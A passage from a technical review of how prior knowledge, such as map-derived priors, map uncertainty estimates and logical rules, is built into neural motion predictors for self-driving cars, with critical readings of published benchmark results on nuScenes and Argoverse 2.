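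$$-\log p_\theta(y_O \mid x_O) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_K^*)^\top \Lambda_K\,(\theta - \theta_K^*) .$$

(The article prints a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the network for moving away from the prior.) The precision comes from the Hessian $H_i$, which measures how sharply the fit worsens when the weights change:

$$\Lambda_i \approx H_i + \gamma\,\Lambda_{i-1} .$$

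With $\gamma$ below 1, the model gradually forgets older tasks. Schlauch and colleagues kept it at 1.

Suppose the knowledge task sets two weights to 2.0, one with a precision of 100 and the other with a precision of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, moving the first to 2.5 adds a penalty of 12.5 nats, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.125. The network therefore adapts mainly through weights that matter little for staying on the road. Suppose also that each observed path adds a precision of 1 to the first weight, and that the paths alone would set it to 3.0. After 100 paths the estimate is 2.5, and after 10,000 it is 2.99. The prior loses influence as data accumulate, even with $\lambda$ fixed.

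A full precision matrix for the image network, which has about 25 million weights, would have some 600 trillion entries. Schlauch and colleagues therefore treat the last layer differently from the rest. The earlier layers turn the scene into a short list of features $h$, and the last layer is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs have correlated outputs. Here the correlation between two scenes depends on the distance between their features:

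$$k(h, h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h - h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right) .$$

They approximate the process with 1,024 fixed functions of $h$, called Fourier features, and a trainable weight for each pair of feature and candidate. This makes the last layer a linear model with about 425,000 weights, so finding its curvature requires little computation. The network can then compute its uncertainty in a single pass. Spectral normalisation, a limit on the earlier layers, helps prevent them from giving very different scenes the same features.

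For the earlier layers, the identity matrix replaces the precision matrix. The penalty pulls all their weights equally towards their values after the knowledge task, whether or not they matter for staying on the road. Most of the network therefore has a prior with a learned centre but no learned width, which is closer to careful pretraining than to a full Bayesian update.

The simplification saves a lot of training time. The 2022 version, which learned a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, took about 120 hours to train on one graphics processor with 10% of the nuScenes data. The 2024 version took 8 hours, compared with 6 for plain CoverNet.

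### Results with little and much data

The 2024 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since its base model dates from 2020, but it tested the prior over a wide range of data sizes. These are the NLLs on nuScenes, averaged over five runs:

| Share of training data | Examples | CoverNet | CoverNet pretrained on map labels | Gaussian-process version, no map prior | Gaussian-process version, map prior |
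|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,186 | 3.47 | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| 30% | 9,656 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| 10% | 3,219 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| 5% | 1,609 | 4.26 | 4.30 | 3.90 | 3.72 |
| 3% | 966 | 4.53 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 3.90 |
| 1% | 322 | 5.23 | 5.52 | 5.48 | 4.40 |

With 1% of the data, the prior lowered the NLL of the Gaussian-process version from 5.48 to 4.40, which raised the geometric mean probability of the correct candidate from 0.4% to 1.2%. With all the data, the NLL fell only from 3.23 to 3.19, a relative increase of 4% in that probability.

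The large gain is measured against a very weak baseline. That baseline scored 5.48, not much better than the 6.03 that would come from giving all 415 candidates equal probability. Plain CoverNet scored 5.23 with the same data, so without the prior, the Gaussian-process layer made the score worse. The gain over plain CoverNet is 0.83 instead of 1.08.

Schlauch and colleagues repeated the test on Argoverse 2, a dataset with 161,379 training examples from six American cities. The prior lowered the NLL from 3.96 to 3.75 with 1% of the data and from 2.74 to 2.69 with all of it. One per cent of Argoverse 2 is about as many examples as 5% of nuScenes, and the gains at those sizes are similar, 0.21 on Argoverse 2 and 0.18 on nuScenes. This suggests that the prior's value depends on the number of examples rather than on the dataset.

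Plain pretraining on the same map labels had mixed results. It starts the second task from the weights learned in the first, with no penalty for moving away from them. With 1% of nuScenes, 98% of the pretrained network's predictions stayed on the road, compared with 81% for plain CoverNet, but its NLL was worse (5.52 against 5.23). It ranked the correct candidate higher on average (53rd against 83rd), so the problem seems to be how it spread its probability across the candidates rather than their order. Schlauch and colleagues suggest that the starting weights were too strongly biased towards drivable paths.

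On Argoverse 2, however, pretraining lowered CoverNet's NLL at every data size. With at least 30% of that dataset, the pretrained CoverNet scored slightly better than the Gaussian-process version with the prior. Across both datasets, the model with the prior did better with up to about 32,000 examples, and the pretrained CoverNet did better from about 48,000. The two models also have different last layers, so the differences between them can't be attributed solely to the prior or pretraining.

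All the models, including those without the prior, received the map as part of the input image. The experiment therefore measures the value of building in the knowledge that vehicles usually stay within the drivable area, not the value of having a map. The network could also learn this pattern from enough observed paths. By the information argument, an ideal forecaster that already modeled vehicle behavior correctly would gain nothing from the prior, which fits the small gain with the full dataset.

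### Training in one city and testing in another

Schlauch and colleagues also trained the models in one of the two nuScenes cities, Boston or Singapore, and tested them in the other. For Argoverse 2, they trained in Palo Alto or Miami and tested in the other five cities. The NLLs of the Gaussian-process version were:

| Training city | Same city, no prior | Same city, with prior | Elsewhere, no prior | Elsewhere, with prior |
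|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.32 | 3.26 | 3.58 | 3.52 |
| Singapore | 3.38 | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Palo Alto | 3.11 | 3.06 | 3.37 | 3.35 |
| Miami | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.11 | 3.09 |

Schlauch and colleagues conclude that the prior makes the model more robust to a change of location, but the figures support a weaker claim. With the prior, the model trained in Boston improved by 0.06 in both Boston and Singapore, so it still did 0.26 worse in Singapore. The model trained in Singapore improved there but not in Boston, so the gap between its results in the two cities grew from 0.27 to 0.34. The gains in new cities ranged from 0 to 0.06, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 0.01 to 0.04.

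One likely reason is that the rule doesn't account for which side of the road cars drive on. They drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but the drivable area includes both sides, so the knowledge task would mark a path on the wrong side as correct. A prior that included the direction of each lane might transfer better.

Pretraining without the penalty was riskier. When the models were trained in Singapore, it improved CoverNet's NLL there from 3.69 to 3.49 but worsened it in Boston from 3.93 to 4.09, a loss that testing only in Singapore would have missed. When the models were trained in Boston, it helped in both cities.

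### Calibration in the 2022 experiment

NLL combines accuracy and calibration. With 3% of nuScenes, for example, the map prior cut the NLL from 4.61 to 3.90. The top candidate was correct slightly less often (12.6% of cases, down from 13.4%), but the correct candidate's average rank rose from 47th to 28th. Better ranking therefore explains part of the NLL improvement, and these figures don't show how much came from calibration.

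The 2022 experiment on nuScenes did report the expected calibration error (ECE). The network in that version keeps a distribution $q$ over all its weights, and training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y_O \mid x_O)\bigr] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_K) ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior. A version with the same kind of weight distribution but no map labels shows the effect of the prior alone:

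| Share of observed paths | Measure | CoverNet | Weight distribution, no map prior | Weight distribution, map prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Accuracy | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| 100% | NLL | 3.40 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| 100% | ECE | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50% | Accuracy | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| 50% | NLL | 3.72 | 3.53 | 3.20 |
| 50% | ECE | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10% | Accuracy | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| 10% | NLL | 4.46 | 4.53 | 3.86 |
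| 10% | ECE | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With 10% of the paths, the prior more than halved the calibration error. An error of 0.07 is large for a network that is right only 10% of the time, so the reduction is useful. The weight distribution alone didn't help with that little data. However, the knowledge task used every training scene while the second task used a tenth of the paths, so the network with the prior had trained on ten times as many scenes. Schlauch and colleagues consider this realistic, since map data cost much less than recorded drives.

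The result was less favourable with other lists of candidate paths. With the full data and a finer list of 2,206 paths, the prior raised the ECE from 0.02 to 0.05 but lowered the NLL from 5.13 to 4.94. With a coarse list of 64 paths, the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.05 and the NLL fell from 1.84 to 1.73. Schlauch and colleagues found it hard to draw conclusions about calibration from these conflicting scores. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

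For the prior to improve calibration, the network must also keep using the weight distribution after training. It normally averages its predictions over seven samples of the weights. When Schlauch and colleagues used only the mean weights, the ECE with the main list and all the data rose from 0.03 to 0.18, worse than plain CoverNet's 0.05.

### Stating the prior over functions

Engineers can also describe the functions they expect instead of the weights. For a network function $f$ and data $D$, the update is

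$$p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\,p(f) .$$

The most common choice for $p(f)$ is a Gaussian process. For example, an engineer predicting traffic at a junction could choose a kernel that strongly correlates traffic at 8 a.m. today with traffic at 8 a.m. tomorrow. The prior then encodes the belief that traffic follows a daily pattern, which would be almost impossible to specify weight by weight.

It is difficult to get a network to follow such a prior. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin and Pförtner, 2024) adds the Gaussian process to the training objective and then fits a normal approximation around the trained network. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes two methods for networks that obey physical equations. The first adjusts a weight prior until it matches the desired function prior, and the second updates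 a set of sample functions directly. The network also has to be flexible enough to match the prior. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) found that even a network with one wide hidden layer can do this if it also learns the shape of its units' responses.

A Gaussian process is a poor way to express a traffic rule, because the rule has little to do with smoothness or rhythm. Rochussen and Fortuin add that such priors reduce Bayesian deep learning to approximate Gaussian-process inference. They also argue that priors and network designs chosen specifically to avoid this are usually poor models of how real data arise. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) take any knowledge that engineers can write as a loss function, such as the distance by which a path leaves the road, and learn a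 weight prior that favours networks with a low loss. For physical rules, healthcare knowledge and fairness requirements, they report better predictions than with standard priors.

### A rough simulator as a prior

SIMPEL, the method that Treven and colleagues developed, uses a simulator to define the function prior. For a car, this can be a bicycle model, a simple set of equations that relates steering and throttle to motion but leaves out skidding. The prior for each output is

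$$h(x) = g(x, \phi) + \tilde{h}(x), \qquad \phi \sim p(\phi), \quad \tilde{h} \sim \mathrm{GP}(0, k) ,$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $\phi$ holds uncertain quantities such as the car's mass, and $\tilde{h}$ is a Gaussian process for whatever the simulator gets wrong. The software draws many values of $\phi$, runs the simulator for each, and adds a random error function. It then trains several networks together so that they fit the data, stay close to these samples and remain different from one another. Their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate.

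The error term acts much like process noise in a Kalman filter. Suppose the uncertain mass alone gives a predicted position a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the engineer allows a standard deviation of 0.4 m for errors in the simulator. The total standard deviation is 0.5 m. If the car skids and ends up 1 m from the predicted position, the squared error is 4 times the stated variance. Without the error term, it would be about 11 times the stated variance.

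Treven and colleagues tested SIMPEL on simulations of a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a racing car, and on a real radio-controlled car. SIMPEL had a low NLL when data were scarce and matched the best alternatives when data were plentiful. Removing the error term made no difference in three of the four simulations. For the pendulum, whose simple simulator left out effects such as friction, removing it made the NLL worse when data were plentiful.

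They also compared SIMPEL with the more common approach of fitting the simulator first and then training a network to correct it. In a one-dimensional example with two data points, both methods predicted the curve well between and beyond the points. But the common approach's uncertainty there was far too large, because it used the simulator only for the prediction. So the same knowledge can improve a forecast without improving its error bars. However, the main comparisons use NLL and squared error, so they don't show how well calibrated SIMPEL is.

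### Do function priors improve calibration?

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that builds on a 2024 paper by Delaunoy and colleagues, measured coverage. It concerns scientific simulators that need so much computation that only a few results are available for training. A network must infer the parameters that produced an observation, such as the infection rate in an epidemic. Networks trained on so few examples are often overconfident, because many weight settings fit the examples equally well.

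The thesis constructs a weight prior that is calibrated before any training. This is possible because an untrained network can have correct coverage if it returns the overall distribution of the parameters for every observation. Tuning the prior according to the functions it produced gave nearly perfect coverage before training, while none of the plain normal priors tested was calibrated. After training on very few simulations, the networks with the tuned prior were conservative, with coverage at or above the stated level. However, the method needed more computation and lost some predictive power, so its regions were less sharp.

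This is the most direct evidence that a function prior can improve calibration, but the prior knowledge is unusually certain because the researchers choose the parameter distribution themselves. In other settings, the prior may be wrong. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that Bayesian learning improves calibration only if the model is well specified. With a wrong prior, a wrong noise model or a crude approximation, Bayesian learning can be no better than ordinary training.

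### Priors learned from related datasets

When engineers can't state their knowledge, related datasets may supply it. Rochussen and Fortuin train one model on many datasets at once to learn a normal distribution over the weights that suits all of them. Networks drawn from this learned prior produced convincing sawtooth curves and heart signals, and recognisable handwritten digits. So even a simple normal distribution can be a meaningful prior on the weights, and training can find one.

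Rochussen and Fortuin then tested whether a good prior makes the method of approximating the posterior unimportant. They compared six methods on three artificial problems and on rainfall in central Europe, where they withheld all observations from Switzerland. The learned prior almost always gave better predictions than the standard one, but large differences between the methods remained, so a good prior doesn't make up for a poor approximation.

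Learned priors can also overfit. In one test, Rochussen and Fortuin had a model learn its prior from just two datasets, on male and female abalone (a sea snail), and then predict the age of infant abalone. The model overfitted when it learned the whole prior. It did best when it learned 80% of the prior and the rest stayed at standard values.

Prior-data fitted networks train on large numbers of artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior, then make predictions for a new dataset in a single pass. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared such a network with a slow, careful calculation of the correct Bayesian answer, and the network came very close. The remaining gap was largest for dataset sizes that had been rare in training. Averaging several separately trained networks improved predictions.

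That accuracy holds for tasks drawn from the chosen prior. Hülskamp and colleagues divide the error into three parts, which come from imperfect training, having few examples of the new task, and a mismatch between the prior and real tasks. Better training reduces only the first, and measuring the third remains an open problem.

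## Maps that may be wrong as inputs to motion prediction

Most motion predictors for self-driving cars use a map as an input to every forecast, though a map can also act as a measurement in a tracking filter or shape a network's weights before the network is trained on real drives. Since 2024, several groups have built networks that also estimate how uncertain the map is, which usually made the forecasts more accurate. These groups have published almost no evidence on whether the forecast probabilities also became more reliable. Out-of-date maps are the hardest case because nothing in the map shows which parts are wrong.

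### How a predictor processes a map

A high-definition (HD) map records lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings to within centimetres. Current predictors receive each line as a row of points. A small network turns each point's coordinates into features, and the predictor combines these with features of the vehicles' recent motion. HiVT, a widely used predictor, uses attention to combine them, weighting nearby map points by learned relevance. Another predictor, DenseTNT, passes information through a graph of map points and then scores possible endpoints. Both output several possible paths for each vehicle.

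A map's coordinates don't show how accurate they are. A predictor trained on accurate maps learns that vehicles nearly always follow the lanes, and it will apply this to a lane that no longer exists. *Uncertainty Matters* (Gogoi, Janjoš et al., 2026) describes a predictor that correctly infers that a driver intends to stay in lane but makes a "confident yet incorrect" forecast because its map shows a false sharp turn.

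Suppose a junction has two possible paths, and 95% of drivers take the one that the current lanes indicate. If one map in ten is out of date and shows the other path, drivers take the mapped path 86% of the time. A predictor that assigns the mapped path a probability of 95% has an average NLL of 0.46 nats, and one that assigns it 86% scores 0.40. If all the maps were up to date, the 95% predictor would score 0.20. Lowering confidence everywhere therefore removes only a small part of the error that outdated maps add. To remove more, the predictor would need information about which maps, or which parts of a map, are doubtful.

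Missing lanes cause a different problem for predictors that choose among candidate paths or endpoints taken from the map, because the candidates for those lanes are missing too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on the first Argoverse dataset by deleting up to 10% of the map points around the true path. The errors of DenseTNT and another map-based predictor rose several-fold. Those of their own predictor rose by only 20–30%, because it had 64 candidate paths from recorded drives as well as 16 that followed mapped roads. With the map intact, however, DenseTNT had the smaller endpoint error, 1.05 m against 1.20 m.

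### Stored, live and corrected maps

| Kind of map | Origin | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | A survey or earlier drives, loaded before the trip | The road has changed since |
| Live | A network's estimate from the car's own cameras | Errors in hidden, distant or badly lit lines |
| Stored and corrected live | A network that combines a stored map with current images | The network copies an old line or drops a correct one |

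Only the stored map counts as context. A live map comes entirely from sensor readings and training, so its errors are those of a learned representation. *RTMap* (2025) is an example of the third kind, in which cars locate themselves in a shared map, detect changes and send back updates, so later drives start with a more up-to-date map.

### Passing on the uncertainty of a live map

Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, extended four live-map networks to state an uncertainty for every point. These were MapTR, MapTRv2, a version of MapTRv2 that also draws lane centrelines, and StreamMapNet, which remembers earlier frames. For each coordinate, the network outputs a position $\mu$ and a scale $b$, which define a Laplace distribution. This has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. If $v$ is the true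 coordinate, training minimises

$$\log(2b) + \frac{|v-\mu|}{b} .$$

As with the calibration term in Unscented KalmanNet, the network's loss is lowest when the error it predicts equals its actual average error. The motion predictor receives $\mu$, $b$ and the probability of each type of line, and learns from recorded drives how to use them.

The networks' uncertainty estimates were larger for distant lines, lines behind parked cars, and pedestrian crossings at night. Map accuracy was measured by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that counts a line as correct if it is close enough to the true one. Producing the uncertainty estimates changed this score by less than 2 points for three of the four networks, but lowered StreamMapNet's from 78 to 70.

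Gu and colleagues tested the maps on nuScenes with HiVT and DenseTNT, which predicted three seconds of motion from two seconds of history. They measured the average error, endpoint error and miss rate of the best of six predicted paths. The miss rate is the share of cases in which that path ended more than 2 m from the true endpoint. With HiVT, including map uncertainty improved all three measures for every map network. The headline gain of 15% is a relative reduction in the miss rate, from 9.8% to 8.3% with MapTR. The average error fell by only 2–4%. With DenseTNT, the change in miss rate ranged from an 8% reduction to a 5% increase.

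These scores ignore the probabilities the predictor gives to its six paths, so it could give the best path a probability of 1% and still get a perfect score. Gu and colleagues left the calibration of the maps to future work because measuring it requires matching each estimated line to a true one.

Better forecasts don't prove that the map is more accurate. DenseTNT had a miss rate of 19.0% with the true centrelines but 15.2% with estimated ones. The estimated map sometimes contained several centrelines for one lane, which gave DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from.

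### Steady driving and changes of direction

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, found that the benefit depends on how the car is moving. They compared the angle through which it turned in the past two seconds with the angle for the next two:

$$\Delta\theta = |\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{future}}| .$$

The change in the car's turning is close to zero on a straight road and in a steady curve. In the lowest range, which held 52% of the nuScenes cases, adding uncertainty to MapTRv2 and HiVT raised the average error from 0.347 to 0.349 m and the endpoint error from 0.598 to 0.602 m. These differences are below 1% and suggest no benefit rather than real harm. When the car's turning changed more, uncertainty reduced the errors. This pattern fits the information argument, since recent motion almost determines the next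 few seconds of steady driving and leaves little for the map to add.

Zhang and colleagues made two forecasts, one with map uncertainty and one without, and trained a small network to weight them. The network gave the forecast without uncertainty an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise. They also replaced the two separate Laplace distributions for each map point with a two-dimensional normal distribution, so that the uncertainty can stretch along a curved kerb.

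With HiVT, the full method cut the miss rate by 10–26% compared with maps without uncertainty, though part of this reduction may come simply from combining two forecasts. The largest gain Zhang and colleagues report, 23.6% with DenseTNT and centrelines, is measured against a weak baseline. In their rerun of the earlier method, adding uncertainty raised the miss rate from 17.2% to 20.8%. The new method's rate of 15.9% is only 7.5% lower than the rate without uncertainty. They measured only accuracy, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

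### Errors that shift a whole line

The earlier methods treat the errors at neighbouring points on a line as independent, but a slightly misaligned camera shifts the whole line. For example, a lane divider might have 50 points, each with a standard deviation of 50 cm. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the line's average sideways position has a standard deviation of only 7 cm. If all the points shift together, it is still 50 cm. A predictor that assumes independence could therefore underestimate the uncertainty in the lane's position by a factor of seven. The laser-scanner filters made the same mistake with their thousands of points.

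Gogoi and colleagues gave each line a covariance matrix that includes shared errors:

$$\Sigma = D + \kappa\,L L^{\top} .$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the independent error of each coordinate, and $L$ describes up to 24 patterns of shared error, such as a sideways shift or a change in curvature. Training starts with $\kappa = 0$ and raises it gradually, because learning the full matrix directly was unstable. For a line with 100 coordinates, this form needs about a quarter as many numbers as the full matrix.

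On nuScenes, with HiVT and estimated centrelines, the miss rate was 7.6% when errors were treated as independent and 5.6% when they were treated as shared. With the true map, it was 5.4%. The improvement came only partly from the better description of uncertainty, since the new training also raised map accuracy from 52 to 59, and an improved mechanism passed the network's confidence in each line to the predictor. In a test with MapTR, this mechanism alone lowered the miss rate from 9.0% to 8.0%, and the full method lowered it to 6.5%.

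Gogoi and colleagues show one map line as evidence of calibration. Its stated uncertainty grows where its error grows. They do not report coverage or calibration error for the maps or the forecasts.

A live-map network can also misclassify lines, for example by labelling a lane divider as a road boundary. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the map network estimate each line's position and type twice, from different layers, and uses the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. With MapTR and HiVT, using type uncertainty alone gave an average error of 0.364 m, compared with 0.372 m for position uncertainty alone and 0.385 m for the method of Gu and colleagues. With DenseTNT, position uncertainty alone made the miss rate much worse, at 42.9% compared with 35.0%.

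All four studies tested HiVT on nuScenes with the centreline version of MapTRv2:

| Map given to HiVT | Average error | Endpoint error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live map without uncertainty | 0.379 m | 0.782 m | 8.5% |
| Gu and colleagues | 0.373 m | 0.749 m | 7.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.366 m | 0.740 m | 7.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.343 m | 0.676 m | 5.7% |
| Gogoi and colleagues | 0.342 m | 0.665 m | 5.6% |
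| True map | 0.336 m | 0.653 m | 5.4% |

The training schedules differed, so small differences between rows mean little. The results may also overstate performance in unfamiliar places. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *D2HDMap*, point out that the standard nuScenes training and test sets overlap geographically, which lets networks memorise streets. MapTRv2's map accuracy is about 30 when the training and test places are separate, compared with 61 on the standard sets.

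### Training with and without a stored map

A network that maps the road live can base its uncertainty on visible signs, such as a van blocking the view of a kerb. A stored map has no such signs, because a lane that workers removed last month looks as precise as the lane beside it. The system has to check the map against the camera images. This check is weakest where the cameras see little, which is also where the stored map would help most.

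*Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate the current map from camera images. The network can also use a stored map and its own earlier estimates of the same place. The software draws both as images, merges them with the camera features and uses them to guide the search for lines. The network receives no input indicating how reliable either source is.

In half of the training examples, the network receives neither its earlier estimates nor the stored map. In 30% it receives only the earlier estimates, and in 20% it receives both. The software also moves about half of the stored lines by up to 6 m, with an average shift of 3 m, roughly the width of a lane. A network that copied the stored map would do badly whenever the map was missing or shifted.

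Peng and colleagues compared this mixture with simpler training schemes on nuScenes. The figures are map accuracy, and the stored maps in the test had shifted lines too:

| Aids during training | Test without stored map | Test with stored map |
|---|---|---|
| Always the stored map | 16.6 | 82.9 |
| Stored map or nothing | 60.6 | 77.4 |
| Earlier estimates, with or without the stored map | 69.0 | 84.4 |
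| All three conditions | 74.0 | 80.9 |

The network trained only with a stored map was almost useless without one. The network trained under all three conditions did best without a map, but with a map it did 3.5 points worse than the best network.

They then altered the stored map in several ways, most of which the network had not met in training:

| Stored map | Map accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6 |
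| Up to 10 false lines added | 85.2 |
| Up to 10 lines deleted | 82.5 |
| About half the lines moved by up to 6 m | 80.9 |
| About half the lines moved by up to 9 m | 80.3 |
| Whole map rotated by up to 15° | 77.0 |
| Whole map moved by up to 3 m | 77.0 |
| Whole map moved by up to 9 m | 74.6 |
| No stored map | 74.0 |

Even with the most damaging change to the map, the network did no worse on average than with no map. But each shift was drawn at random, so the averages include many mild cases. As a harder test, Peng and colleagues mirrored the whole map about the direction of travel, which produces a plausible road in the wrong place. In the examples they show, the network followed the real road, but they give no score for this test. They also didn't measure how confident the network was in its lines or pass its maps to a motion predictor.

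### Copying the map in new places

Shon and colleagues tested the same network design in places absent from training. Its map accuracy was 80.7 with an exact stored map and 38.4 without one, a gap of 42 points, compared with about 12 in the original tests. They suspect that the network learned to copy the stored map, which contains the lines it has to output. They left the stored maps unaltered in this experiment, which may have encouraged copying. Still, cameras alone gave much poorer maps in new places, so there is less evidence there for correcting an outdated map.

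Their alternative is to supply only the lines along which cars drive. The network can't copy these, because it has to output lane dividers, boundaries and crossings. Removing this simpler map lowered accuracy by only 7 points, from 44.8 to 37.8. But 44.8 is far below the 80.7 reached with the exact full map, so this method reduces dependence on the map but loses most of the benefit of a correct one.

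Even an up-to-date map can cause errors if the car misjudges its own position. Shon and colleagues added random errors with standard deviations of 1 m in position and 2.5° in heading, and accuracy fell from 44.8 to 29.8. Training with such errors raised it to 33.3. Both results are below the 37.8 achieved without a stored map, but the position errors also disturbed the network's memory of its earlier estimates, so the map was not the only cause of the drop.

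### Evidence from real road changes

Researchers usually simulate an old map by editing a current one. For example, *Mind the map! Accounting for existing map information when estimating online HDMaps* (2023) deletes half of the lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, adds a few false crossings and slightly warps the rest. *M3TR* (2024) argues that most artificial changes are not logically consistent with the sensor data. If random edits leave a lane one metre wide, a network can learn to detect the error from the map alone. That skill wouldn't help with a real old map, which was once accurate and still looks plausible.

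Real examples of outdated maps are scarce. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) collected over 200 drives on which the road no longer matched the map. Networks trained on artificial changes could detect some of the real ones, but they performed considerably worse because the artificial data differed from the real data.

In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, trained map-correcting networks with various artificial changes and tested them on real changes from several years of driving. They still found a substantial gap between performance on artificial and real changes, which they say limits the usefulness of current models. The score of 80.9 for *Uni-PrevPredMap* with shifted lines therefore probably overstates its accuracy with a genuinely outdated map.

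More realistic training maps seem to help. *ArgoTweak* (2025) edited maps by hand to create believable earlier versions of real streets, and relabelled the real changes from *Trust, but Verify* for testing. Training on the hand-edited maps significantly reduced the gap between artificial and real changes.

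## Rules and plans as logical constraints on a network's outputs

A motion predictor learns from recorded drives how much to rely on its map. A rule such as "stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present" can act more directly, by making some outputs impossible. The outputs always obey the rule, but the network may still confidently confuse the things it mentions, such as red lights and pedestrians. Several methods reduce this overconfidence, though the largest improvements so far have been on small artificial tasks.

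### Deleting the outcomes that break the rule

Suppose a network looks at a dashcam image and estimates a 30% chance that the light is red, a 20% chance that a pedestrian is present, and a 70% chance that the right action is to drive on. If it treats these as independent, there is a 44% chance of at least one reason to stop, and a 31% chance of driving on in spite of one. The rule forbids that combination. Let $w$ be a complete outcome, with a yes or no for each of the three, and let $\varphi(w)$ be 1 if the outcome obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. Deleting the forbidden outcomes and renormalising the rest gives

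$$p(w \mid x, \varphi) = \frac{p(w \mid x)\,\varphi(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(w' \mid x)\,\varphi(w')} .$$

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to stop, car stops | 13% | 19% |
| Reason to stop, car drives on | 31% | 0% |
| No reason to stop, car stops | 17% | 24% |
| No reason to stop, car drives on | 39% | 57% |

The rule raises the probability of stopping from 30% to 43%, but it lowers the probability that there is a reason to stop from 44% to 19%. This happens because the calculation counts the network's higher probability for driving on as evidence that the road is clear. That is right if this probability comes from separate information, such as the movement of the cars ahead. If it is only a guess from the same image, the rule has made the system less likely to detect a pedestrian.

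Many neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, avoid this problem. Their network estimates only the concepts, here "red light" and "pedestrian", and a program $\beta$ works out the action $y$ from them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c) = y} p(c \mid x) .$$

In the example, the probability of stopping is then 44%.

A plan can constrain a network's outputs in the same way as a rule. Suppose a predictor gives an aircraft a 50% chance of turning left, 30% of flying straight on and 20% of turning right. If the flight plan rules out a right turn, the chance of turning left rises to 62.5% and the chance of flying straight on rises to 37.5%.

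### Penalties and guarantees

Engineers can apply a rule during training only, or build it into the network permanently. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced the best-known training penalty:

$$\text{semantic loss} = -\log \sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\,\varphi(w) .$$

The sum is the total probability of the outcomes that obey the rule. In the dashcam example it is 69%, so the penalty is 0.37 nats. Calculating the penalty requires no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images. On three standard image collections with few labels, the method matched or came close to the best results of its time.

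The penalty applies only during training. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that penalties allow trade-offs and do not by themselves guarantee compliance on future inputs. A network trained this way may still output a command to drive on at a red light.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) presents a network layer that gives zero probability to every output that breaks a given rule, both in training and in use. In tests, the layer's outputs always obeyed the rules, and it was more accurate than competing methods at tasks such as finding paths and predicting preferences.

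The sum is difficult to compute because of its size, since even thirty yes-or-no outputs have over a billion combinations. Software can compile the rule into a circuit that computes the sum without listing them all, but Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially. *Casper* (2026) describes a layer that aims to guarantee compliance at larger scales, with no engineering beyond writing down the rule.

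### Reasoning shortcuts

A guarantee that a network's outputs comply with a rule doesn't ensure that its "red light" output corresponds to actual red lights. Suppose engineers train the network on images labelled only "stop" or "go", because marking every light and pedestrian would be expensive. A network that reports each red light as a pedestrian and each pedestrian as a red light will still get every action right, because both require stopping.

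Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. If $\alpha$ is the function that swaps the concepts, then

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

for every combination of concepts in the training data. The swapped network obeys the rule and gives the correct action the same probability as a network with the right concepts, so neither the rule nor the training loss can tell them apart. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that standard training therefore has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut.

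The harm appears when someone reuses the network's concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the example of a vehicle that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the vehicle may drive at the pedestrians.

Additional rules can sometimes expose the error. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The rule "red light or pedestrian" has such a symmetry, because swapping the two doesn't change it. Suppose the network already recognises green lights, and engineers add the rule that a signal never shows red and green together. When someone crosses at a green light, a network that has swapped the two concepts mistakes the pedestrian for a red light, so it reports both red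 and green and breaks the new rule.

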